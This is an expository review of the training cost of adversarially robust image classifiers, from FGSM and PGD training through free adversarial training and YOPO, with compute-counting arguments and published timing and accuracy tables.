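# The training cost of adversarially robust image classifiers, and what it suggests for AI safety

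## Adversarial training and how its cost is counted

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered to fool it. The developer searches for such inputs during training and trains the model to answer correctly on them. Researchers have studied the method most closely in image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. It is one of the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, but *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) puts its cost at 3 to 30 times that of training an ordinary network.

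Much research since 2019 has tried to lower this cost. The outcome matters outside computer vision too, because one worry in AI safety is whether developers can train a safe system at close to the cost of an unsafe one ("training competitiveness"). Whether the extra cost is necessary depends on what one counts, and published counts differ even for a single training step.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

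*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. For images, this is a picture that looks almost exactly like the original but gets a different label. In the best-known case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon.

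The attacker has to work within a limit, because anyone could fool a classifier by painting over the whole picture. The usual limit is a radius, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. Researchers normally assume the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting).

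Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of alterations δ within the allowed radius. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most. The developer then chooses weights that keep the average loss low despite such alterations, which is the outer minimisation. If δ is fixed at zero, the formula describes ordinary training, so the extra work per update comes from the maximisation.

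For networks of practical size nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, and training substitutes an attack for it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each pixel by the full ε in that direction.

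A small example shows how the step works. An image has four pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.60), and a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2) answers "cat" when the score w·x − 0.1 is positive. The score is 0.2, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, so they lower the pixels with positive weights and raise the others. With ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, the altered image is (0.469, 0.431, 0.269, 0.631). The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.031 × 8 ≈ 0.25, to about −0.05. The classifier no longer answers "cat", although no pixel has changed by more than about 3% of its range.

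Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that this arithmetic explains why adversarial examples exist. If an input has n values and the average weight has magnitude m, the score can change by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even with an average weight magnitude of 0.01, the score can change by almost 1.

For a linear model FGSM finds the worst alteration exactly. A deep network is only roughly linear, and only close to the original image, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and measures the gradient afresh at each:

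xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any pixel outside the allowed radius back to its edge. PGD-K means PGD with K steps. Mądry and his co-authors used K = 7 for their CIFAR-10 network, with steps of 2/255, a radius of 8/255 and a random starting point inside it. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

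### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and radius. The two can differ greatly. For example, the standard CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.01% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under PGD-20.

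The name of the attack matters because another attack may succeed where that one failed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst permitted alteration, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with several attacks, and it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

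Running the attack for more steps does not always fix this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. A fixed step size can leave the attack stuck on a plateau however long it runs. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this second effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing the network's output scores by a constant. The rescaling changes none of the network's decisions, but it made the same PGD attack far more effective.

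Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but searches differently. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

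AutoAttack has since become the common test, and it still finds errors that PGD misses. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain PGD scored 48.4% under PGD-10, 46.3% under PGD-50 and 44.3% under AutoAttack. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between competing training methods, so a claim that one method matches another with less compute means little unless both were tested with the same strong attack.

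Nearly all the evidence comes from five datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and researchers usually allow a large radius, 0.3 of the full pixel range. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, and the usual radius is 8/255. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and papers on it tend to use smaller radii, such as 2/255 or 4/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet that takes less compute to train on.

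### The cost of one update

A network learns through repeated small updates to its weights. In standard training, each update takes one forward pass, which computes the network's outputs for a batch of images, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Adversarial training with PGD-K runs the attack before each update, and every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass.

The common method counts every forward-backward pair as the same amount of compute. A K-step attack takes K pairs and the weight update takes one more, so each training iteration takes K + 1 times as much compute as in standard training, or 8 times as much for PGD-7 and twice as much for a single-step attack. Shafahi and his co-authors give this K + 1 figure. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) derives it the same way and adds that the finished model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary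 one. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives a rougher version, in which an N-step attack makes training N times slower.

Assuming that an attack step takes as much computation as a weight update overestimates the computation adversarial training needs. In each layer, a full backward pass computes the gradient for the layer's weights and the gradient for its input, which it passes to the previous layer. Computing each gradient takes about as much computation as the forward pass. A weight update needs both, but an attack step needs only the input gradient because it doesn't change the weights.

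If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, a standard update takes 3 units (one for the forward pass, two for the gradients) and an attack step takes 2. An adversarial update with K attack steps therefore takes 2K + 3 units, and the per-update multiplier is (2K + 3)/3. The last column below is calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

| Attack steps K | Common count, K + 1 | Refined count, (2K + 3)/3 |
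|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 |

However large K gets, the refinement never removes more than a third of the bill.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this kind of estimate with a tool that counts a program's arithmetic operations. Their training loop, with a ten-step attack, used 27 times the operations of one forward pass. A standard update uses about 3 times, so the multiplier is 9. The formula gives 23 units for ten steps. The other four units come from TRADES, a loss that compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the attacked one. TRADES adds one forward pass during the attack and three units of work in the update.

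Papers on language models use both conventions. With N parameters and D tokens of text, a forward pass takes about 2ND operations and a full backward pass 4ND. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) puts an attack step at 4ND, which is the refined count. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) counts the full 4ND for every backward pass, in the search as well as in training, so a forward-backward pair comes to 6ND. One paper could therefore report 50% more search compute than another for the same attack.

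Which count is right for a real training run depends on the code. Wong and colleagues timed several methods with the same network and graphics card. An epoch (one pass through the training set) of PGD-7 took 104.94 seconds, and an epoch's worth of plain forward-backward pairs took 13.08 seconds. The ratio is 8.0, which matches the common count. The program probably computed the weight gradients at every attack step and threw them away, as automatic-differentiation software does unless the programmer prevents it. So careful code could achieve a ratio of roughly 5.7 for PGD-7, though researchers have often trained with a ratio of 8.

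Either way, the computation required rises linearly with the number of attack steps. *A2* (2022) reports that generating attacks for one large network took 19.75 seconds with one step, 147.09 with ten and 287.76 with twenty. Each additional step therefore took about 14 seconds, on top of a small fixed overhead.

### The cost of a whole training run

The per-update multiplier compares two updates of the same model. A training bill also depends on how many updates there are and how large the model is. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) splits the running time into network passes per example, number of examples and number of epochs. The last two together, for a given batch size, fix the number of updates. Adding model size gives a total multiplier with three factors:

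total multiplier = per-update multiplier × ratio of the numbers of updates × ratio of the costs of one standard update

The last factor is roughly the ratio of model sizes when the batch sizes are equal. Suppose a developer uses PGD-7, commonly counted as a factor of 8, trains for twice as many updates as a standard run needs, and picks a network four times as large because small ones do not learn to be robust. The total multiplier is 8 × 2 × 4 = 64. An attack that needs less compute would reduce only the first factor.

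Two of the three factors are ratios to a standard run, and the choice of that run can change them greatly. Using training techniques from speed competitions, Wong and his co-authors cut a PGD-7 run on CIFAR-10 to ten epochs and 17.5 minutes. That is about 2% of the 780 minutes that Shafahi's group needed for its standard run, but the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of robust training, because the two groups used different networks and training recipes. Ten epochs of standard training with Wong's network and techniques would take about 2.2 minutes, and relative to that run the multiplier is again 8.

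A matched baseline of this kind, with the same network, hardware and schedule, is the right one for judging a training method. It is less suited to telling a developer how much extra compute robustness requires, because a standard model might not have needed the same network or number of epochs. A developer who does not care about robustness can choose the run that reaches good clean accuracy with the least compute. The fair comparison is between that run and the one that reaches the desired robust accuracy with the least compute. Papers seldom report both. Pan and Yao timed more than twenty adversarial training methods under identical settings but did not include standard training, so their figures show how the methods compare with one another but not how much longer they take than standard training.

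The gap between the two baselines can be very wide. The per-update multiplier in Bartoldson and colleagues' work is only 9, but their most robust CIFAR-10 model trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. That equals 10,000 passes through the original training set, compared with about 205 in Mądry's recipe, which is also adversarial.

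## From single-step to multi-step training, 2014 to 2018

Adversarial training was slow from the start. Christian Szegedy and his co-authors, who described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and altered images. They found the altered images with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, which was so slow inside the training loop that the method was hardly usable. FGSM is much faster because it needs only one gradient per image, and Goodfellow and colleagues recommended it partly for that reason. Four years later the leading method again used a slow inner loop, because networks trained on single-step examples resisted single-step attacks but few others.

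### Training on single-step examples

Goodfellow and his co-authors trained an MNIST network on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

They generated new altered images throughout training, so the attack always fitted the current weights. With a radius of 0.25 of the pixel range, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained instead on images with every pixel randomly moved up or down by the same amount still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. The effects of random changes on a network's score mostly cancel out, so such images rarely expose its weak points. The robustness came from searching for a harmful direction, even though the search took only one step.

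Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied this kind of training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on 50 machines and replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial versions. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that moves an image towards the class the network considers least likely. They chose the radius at random for each image, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed radius became robust only at that radius.

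The adversarially trained network reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet against the same single-step attack at 16/255, compared with 29.5% for a standard network. Its clean accuracy was 77.6%, less than one percentage point below the standard network's. Only half the images needed an attack step, so by the usual count an update took about one and a half times as much compute as in standard training. But a 20-step version of the attack cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, hardly better than the standard network's 0.7%.

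### Label leaking

Kurakin and his co-authors also found that a network trained and tested with ordinary FGSM classified the attacked images more accurately than the clean ones, an effect they called label leaking.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the pattern it adds to a photograph of a cat depends on the label "cat". The pattern comes from a single gradient and is fairly predictable. If the network's gradients produce a similar pattern for every cat picture, the network can learn to identify cats from the pattern without relying on the rest of the picture. One long step can overshoot, so such a pattern can lower the loss instead of raising it.

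Kurakin and his co-authors count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies one made without it. They re-examined the MNIST network of 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to notice from the overall error rate. The effect vanished when the attack replaced the true label, for example with the network's most likely answer. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to predict.

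Label leaking makes FGSM a poor test, but it cannot fully explain why single-step training failed. The ImageNet network that fell to 1.5% had trained on the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label. Mądry and colleagues saw the failure on smaller datasets too. With a large radius, networks trained on FGSM examples fitted those examples but had no robustness to PGD. With a small radius, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples, which made FGSM a reasonable attack for training. Later research on catastrophic overfitting explains the failure more fully.

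### PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The obvious remedy was to use more attack steps, and Kurakin's group had tried it. Training on iterative examples took a lot of computation, produced no robustness and lowered clean accuracy. The group suspected that success would require much larger models. The following year, Mądry and his co-authors made multi-step training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD-7 from a random start, with steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. They then updated the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images and discarded those images.

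Seven steps of 2/255 can change a pixel by 14/255, almost the full width of the allowed range (16/255). The attack can therefore get close to any corner of that range from nearly any starting point. Because the attack starts from a new random point each time an image comes up in training, Mądry and his co-authors saw no benefit in restarting it several times per update.

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best attack. Mądry and his co-authors justify this with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and the altered image is a true maximiser of the inner problem, the gradient at that image can be used as the gradient for the whole min-max problem. Neither condition holds exactly, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the adversarial loss still fell steadily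 during training. The argument is also a reason to care about the quality of the attack, since the theorem does not cover gradients taken at a poor approximation of the maximum.

The CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 and 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% on clean images for the same architecture under standard training. On MNIST, Mądry's group trained against a 40-step attack with step size 0.01 and radius 0.3. The resulting network had 89.3% accuracy under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts, but by the common count of forward-backward passes, each training update took 41 times the compute of a standard one.

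Network size mattered as well. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer for every image when Mądry's group trained them with PGD. For CIFAR-10, the group made its network's layers ten times wider. The group advised training a sufficiently large network and using "the strongest possible adversary", both of which require more compute.

### Why PGD training gained trust

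Many other defences of the time reported higher robust accuracy, often without any inner loop. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, so PGD could not find the adversarial examples that still existed.

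Some defences, for example, pass the image through a filter that has no usable derivative. Athalye and his co-authors ran the filter normally on the forward pass and computed the gradient on the backward pass as if the filter had left the image unchanged. This approximation was good enough for the attack because such filters change the image only slightly. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part.

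Both remaining defences used adversarial training. Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. The other defence, by Taesik Na and colleagues, saved compute by generating multi-step examples once, on an earlier network, and using only single-step attacks while training the final network. It kept 15% accuracy at about half that radius.

PGD training adds nothing to the network that could hide its gradients, and the test results are consistent with this. Athalye and his co-authors list signs that a network's gradients are useless to an attacker, such as a single-step attack succeeding more often than an iterative one, or an attack that uses another network's gradients succeeding more often than one that uses the target's own. Mądry's network showed neither sign. PGD lowered its accuracy more than FGSM did, and PGD-7 lowered it more when using the network's own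 gradients (to 50.0%) than when using those of a separately trained copy (to 64.2%).

This was strong evidence that the robustness was real. But Athalye and his co-authors cautioned that training against one kind of alteration gives only limited protection against other kinds, and that researchers had found adversarial training hard to scale to ImageNet.

### Measured slowdowns

The slowdown from PGD training depended on the code and hardware as well as the number of steps. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, timed standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the same two V100 graphics cards, the same settings and 155 epochs each. A ResNet-50 took 1.1 hours with standard training and 6.8 hours with adversarial training, or 6.2 times as long. A larger network, WideResNet-28x10, took 2.2 and 14.7 hours, or 6.7 times as long.

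Their attack had ten steps, so the predicted ratio is 11 by the common count and 7.7 by the refined count. The table compares these runs with three from Shafahi and colleagues. The ratios and predictions are calculated from the published times and step counts.

| Run | Attack steps K | Measured ratio | Common count, K + 1 | Refined count, (2K + 3)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.2 | 11 | 7.7 |
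| Gupta and colleagues, WideResNet-28x10, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.7 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |

Gupta's ratios are lower than even the refined count, and rounding in the published hours is too small to explain the gap. A likely reason is work that takes the same time in standard and adversarial training, such as loading images and exchanging weight gradients between the two cards. Adding the same amount of time to both runs lowers the ratio between them. If attack steps take as long as the refined count assumes, this work would have to take up 15% of the standard run for the WideResNet and 22% for the ResNet-50 to produce the measured ratios. Under the common count, it would have to take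 up 43% and 48%, which seems too high for networks of this size.

Gupta's training therefore slowed down less with ten attack steps than Wong, Rice and Kolter's did with seven, for which they measured a ratio of 8.0. Still, every run in the table with seven or more steps took more than six times as long as standard training.

Gupta and his co-authors collected these timings to argue that part of the work was unnecessary. Their fully trained network responded to adversarial examples from the early epochs almost as it did to clean images, so those examples had contributed little to its robustness. Training on clean images first and switching to PGD later cut the total time by a factor of up to 2.5, with similar or better accuracy. The switch had to come before the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, because a network that had already converged on clean images adapted poorly. The method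 saves time by running the inner loop for fewer epochs, without weakening the attack.

### ImageNet on large clusters

CIFAR-10 runs took days at worst. Shafahi's group reports that Mądry's method took about four days on a single Titan X card. ImageNet has more than 20 times as many training images, and each is much larger. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018), which proposed training on noisy images instead, left PGD training out of its ImageNet comparison because it estimated that one run would take over 1,500 days on one Titan card.

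Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported the first ImageNet run with PGD training. They trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and attacked images for about six days, using 53 workers with one P100 graphics card each, 50 active and three in reserve. The strongest attacks in their tests had ten steps of up to 2/255 and a radius of 16/255. They list no separate settings for the attacks used in training.

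Both their training and their tests used targeted attacks, in which the attacker must make the network choose a particular wrong class. Athalye and his co-authors had recommended targeted tests for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes include many near-duplicates, and mistaking one breed of dog for another means little. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out than attacks that can cause any error, so robust accuracy tends to be higher under them. The ImageNet figures in this section are therefore not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

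PGD training gave a poor result for the compute it used. Accuracy under the strongest attack was 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for Kurakin's single-step network. Kannan and her co-authors then added logit pairing, an extra loss term that pushes the network's output scores for a clean image and its attacked version closer together, and reported 27.9%. Later in 2018, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* described a stronger targeted attack that reduced the network's accuracy to 0.6% at the same radius.

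Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, had much more success with a more intensive attack. They took 30 attack steps of 1/255 before every update, with a radius of 16/255 and random target classes, and trained only on attacked images. On 128 V100 GPUs, 110 epochs took 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152. They estimated that this training took about 30 times as much computation as standard training, which implies that the same cluster could have trained a standard ResNet-101 in about an hour and a quarter.

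Under a ten-step targeted attack, the ResNet-101 scored 49.7% and the ResNet-152 scored 52.5%. Adding layers that smooth out noise inside the network raised the ResNet-152's score to 55.7%, and that network still scored 42.6% when the attack ran for 2,000 steps. Most of the robustness therefore came from the adversarial training, and the new layers added about three points.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) used this set-up, including the 30 steps and the targeted attacks, but let the radius vary. After 30 epochs at a radius of 16/255, the method gives each image its own radius and raises or lowers it depending on whether an attack succeeds. Training a ResNet-50 took 92 hours on 64 V100 cards. This includes up to two extra ten-step attacks per image to choose the radius, so plain adversarial training would take less time.

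| Run | Hardware | Time | Card-days | Attack steps in training | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, Inception v3 | 53 P100 | about 6 days | 318 | not listed (up to 10 in tests) | not listed (up to 16/255 in tests) |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-101 | 128 V100 | 38 hours | 203 | 30 | 16/255 |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 128 V100 | 52 hours | 277 | 30 | 16/255 |
| Balaji and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 64 V100 | 92 hours | 245 | 30, plus up to 20 to set the radius | 16/255, then per image |
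| Balaji and colleagues, ResNet-101 | 128 GPUs | 78 hours | 416 | as above | as above |
| Balaji and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 128 GPUs | 94 hours | 501 | as above | as above |

Card-days are the number of cards multiplied by the running time. All six runs trained with targeted attacks.

Balaji's group also trained networks with a fixed radius for comparison. Their plain ResNet-152 scored 40.4% under a 1,000-step targeted attack at 16/255, so Xie's result, unlike the one for logit pairing, held up when a second group checked it. The network's clean accuracy was 57.3%, about 20 percentage points below that of a ResNet-152 with standard training. Varying the radius recovered half of that loss but cut robust accuracy at 16/255 to 27.9%.

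### The belief in a strong inner attack

By 2019 researchers had good reasons to think that robustness required a strong attack in the inner loop and that training would therefore take several times as much compute. Single-step training had failed on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Athalye's attacks had broken most of the defences that avoided adversarial training. The best ImageNet result had come from the run with the most attack steps. Kannan's group recommended training with "full iterative attacks" for even minimal robustness on ImageNet. Shafahi's group wrote that single-step training gave no robustness to PGD, even with a random change to the image before the step.

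The evidence that robustness required extra training steps was weaker than the evidence for the robustness itself. Kannan's and Xie's runs differed in architecture, in the mix of clean and attacked images and probably in the number of steps, so the large gap between their results does not show what the extra steps contributed. Kurakin's failure with iterative examples showed that more steps were not sufficient, and Mądry's results at small radii showed that they were not always necessary. The experiments established that the single-step recipes of the time did not work, but left open whether a better single-step recipe could.

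## Reusing gradients to remove the extra cost, 2019

PGD training discards the weight gradients from the attack steps, as well as the altered images once the network has trained on them. It also recomputes the deeper layers' part of the pixel gradient at every step, although that part may change little between neighbouring steps. In 2019 three groups each found a way to reuse one of these three results. All three reported robust accuracy about the same as or better than that of PGD training, in a fraction of the time. Reuse explains only part of the speedup, because the faster methods also made fewer passes through the training data.

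### Free adversarial training

The backward pass of an ordinary weight update already does nearly all the computation needed for the pixel gradient. Standard training stops at the first layer because the weight update doesn't require the pixel gradient, but continuing to the pixels takes almost no extra computation. In free adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues use the weight gradient to improve the network and the pixel gradient from the same pass to improve the attack.

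One pass gives only one attack step, and a strong attack needs several. Shafahi's group therefore trains on the same minibatch (the batch of images used for one update) m times in a row, which they call minibatch replay. To keep the total number of updates constant, they divide the number of epochs by m. If a standard run has N epochs and τ is the learning rate, the algorithm sets δ to zero, runs for N/m epochs, and repeats these four lines m times for every minibatch:

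g_θ = average over the minibatch of ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

g_x = ∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)

θ ← θ − τ · g_θ

δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)

The first two lines share one forward and one backward pass. The third line is an ordinary weight update on the altered images. The fourth moves each pixel by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts the result back to the allowed range. δ carries over to the next minibatch, so each new image starts with the alteration made for an old one.

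The resulting attack is cruder than PGD-7. Both gradients are computed using the weights from before the update, so each alteration is one update out of date when the network trains on it. The step is also as long as the radius, so a pixel's alteration can only be −ε, 0 or ε.

Suppose a standard run lasts 200 epochs of 400 minibatches each, which is close to the length of Mądry's recipe. The three kinds of training compare as follows by the common count.

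| Training | Epochs | Weight updates | Forward-backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| PGD-7 | 200 | 80,000 | 640,000 |
| Free, m = 8 | 25 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

Free training uses a single pass for both the attack and the update. Each image comes up 25 times instead of 200, but with eight replays each time, it still takes part in 200 updates. The attack is weaker on average than in PGD-7 training. The first replay uses an alteration left over from a different image, the second uses one that has had a single step on the right image, and only the eighth uses one that has had seven. The average is 3.5 steps, while every PGD-7 update uses seven.

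This was enough on CIFAR-10. Shafahi's group trained a WideResNet with several values of m and compared the results with the PGD-7 network that Mądry's group had published.

| Training | Time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 780 | 95.01% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 2 | 816 | 91.45% | 33.92% |
| Free, m = 4 | 800 | 87.83% | 41.15% |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 85.96% | 46.82% |
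| Free, m = 10 | 785 | 83.94% | 46.31% |
| PGD-7 | 5,418 | 87.25% | 45.84% |

With m = 8, free training took five minutes longer than standard training and about a seventh as long as PGD-7 training. Its robust accuracy was slightly higher than PGD-7's and remained so under longer attacks of the same type, with 46.19% against 45.29% under PGD-100. Across five training runs, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

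Free training's lead over PGD-7 was larger on CIFAR-100. Free training with m = 8 took 780 minutes and reached 62.13% clean and 25.88% robust accuracy, while PGD-7 took 5,157 minutes and reached 59.87% and 22.76%. Using a shorter attack, PGD-2, saved less time than free training and gave a less robust model, taking 2,053 minutes and reaching only 17.08% robust accuracy.

The method also needs little extra memory, since it stores only one alteration for each image in the current minibatch. In their 2026 benchmark, Pan and Yao measured a peak of 1.4 GB of GPU memory for free training on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 GB for plain PGD training.

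The ImageNet run did the most to change what small groups could attempt. Shafahi's group trained a ResNet-50 at a radius of 2/255 on one workstation with four P100 cards in just under 50 hours. That is about 8 card-days, compared with 200 to 500 for the earlier ImageNet runs on large clusters. With m = 4, the network had 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% robust accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 76.0% and 0.05% for a standard network. The gap in card-days overstates the gain in efficiency, because the cluster runs defended a radius eight times as large, though against targeted attacks, and most used larger networks.

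### The price of replay

Free training has a total multiplier of about 1 by construction, because it makes as many updates as the standard run and each takes about the same amount of compute. But the network sees less variety, because it makes only N/m passes through the data.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.45% at m = 2 to 83.94% at m = 10, but replay explains only part of the drop, since making a network resistant to attack usually lowers its clean accuracy somewhat. To isolate the effect of replay, Shafahi and his co-authors also replayed minibatches in standard training, with no attack. Clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets stayed above that of the PGD-7 networks even at m = 16, but dropped sharply at larger values of m. They suggest that a network may forget what it learned. In the worst case, all the informative images of one class come early in an epoch, and the network then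 sees nothing useful about that class for a long time.

The useful number of replays was lower on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell from 71.2% at m = 2 to 58.1% at m = 8, and robust accuracy peaked at m = 4, so increasing m from 4 to 8 lowered both.

*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) later showed how much ImageNet accuracy can drop when training has too few epochs. The method it studied adds adversarial examples to training to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and takes seven times the standard compute. Cutting training from 105 epochs to 15 cancelled the extra compute but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 77.0% to 66.8%. Attacking only a fifth of the images, with one step and reused gradients, kept compute at the standard level and gave 76.5%, slightly above the 76.2% of standard training.

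The comparison least favorable to free training comes from Shafahi's own paper. Shafahi and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, once with free training and once against PGD-2, a weak attack that takes fairly little compute.

| Training | Time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 4, ResNet-50 | 3,016 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
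| PGD-2, ResNet-50 | 10,435 | 64.1% | 36.4% |
| Free, m = 4, ResNet-152 | about 7,200 | 64.4% | 36.0% |

PGD-2 took 3.5 times as long as free training and was better by about four points on both measures. Free training could match it by using a larger network, the ResNet-152, which took about 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50 (the time in the table is calculated from this ratio). At the same level of robustness, the speed-up on the hardest dataset therefore fell from a factor of 3.5 to about 1.4, and the larger network also takes more compute to run after training.

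### YOPO: attack steps through the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, exploited the fact that an alteration enters the network through its first layer and reaches deeper layers only through that layer's output. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is therefore a product of two parts:

∇ₓL = p · ∇ₓf₀(x + δ)

Here f₀ is the first layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass, but the other part involves only the first layer, which is a small share of a deep network. YOPO computes p, holds it fixed for n attack steps through the first layer, and then recomputes it. After m such rounds, the attack has taken m × n steps using only m full passes and a small amount of extra computation in the first layer. YOPO also collects a weight gradient in each round and applies the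 sum in a single update. Zhang and his co-authors derived the method from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory, but the chain rule is enough to explain how it works.

Zhang and colleagues point out that free training is nearly the special case of YOPO with n = 1. The main difference is that free training updates the weights after every pass, while YOPO updates them only after finishing with the minibatch.

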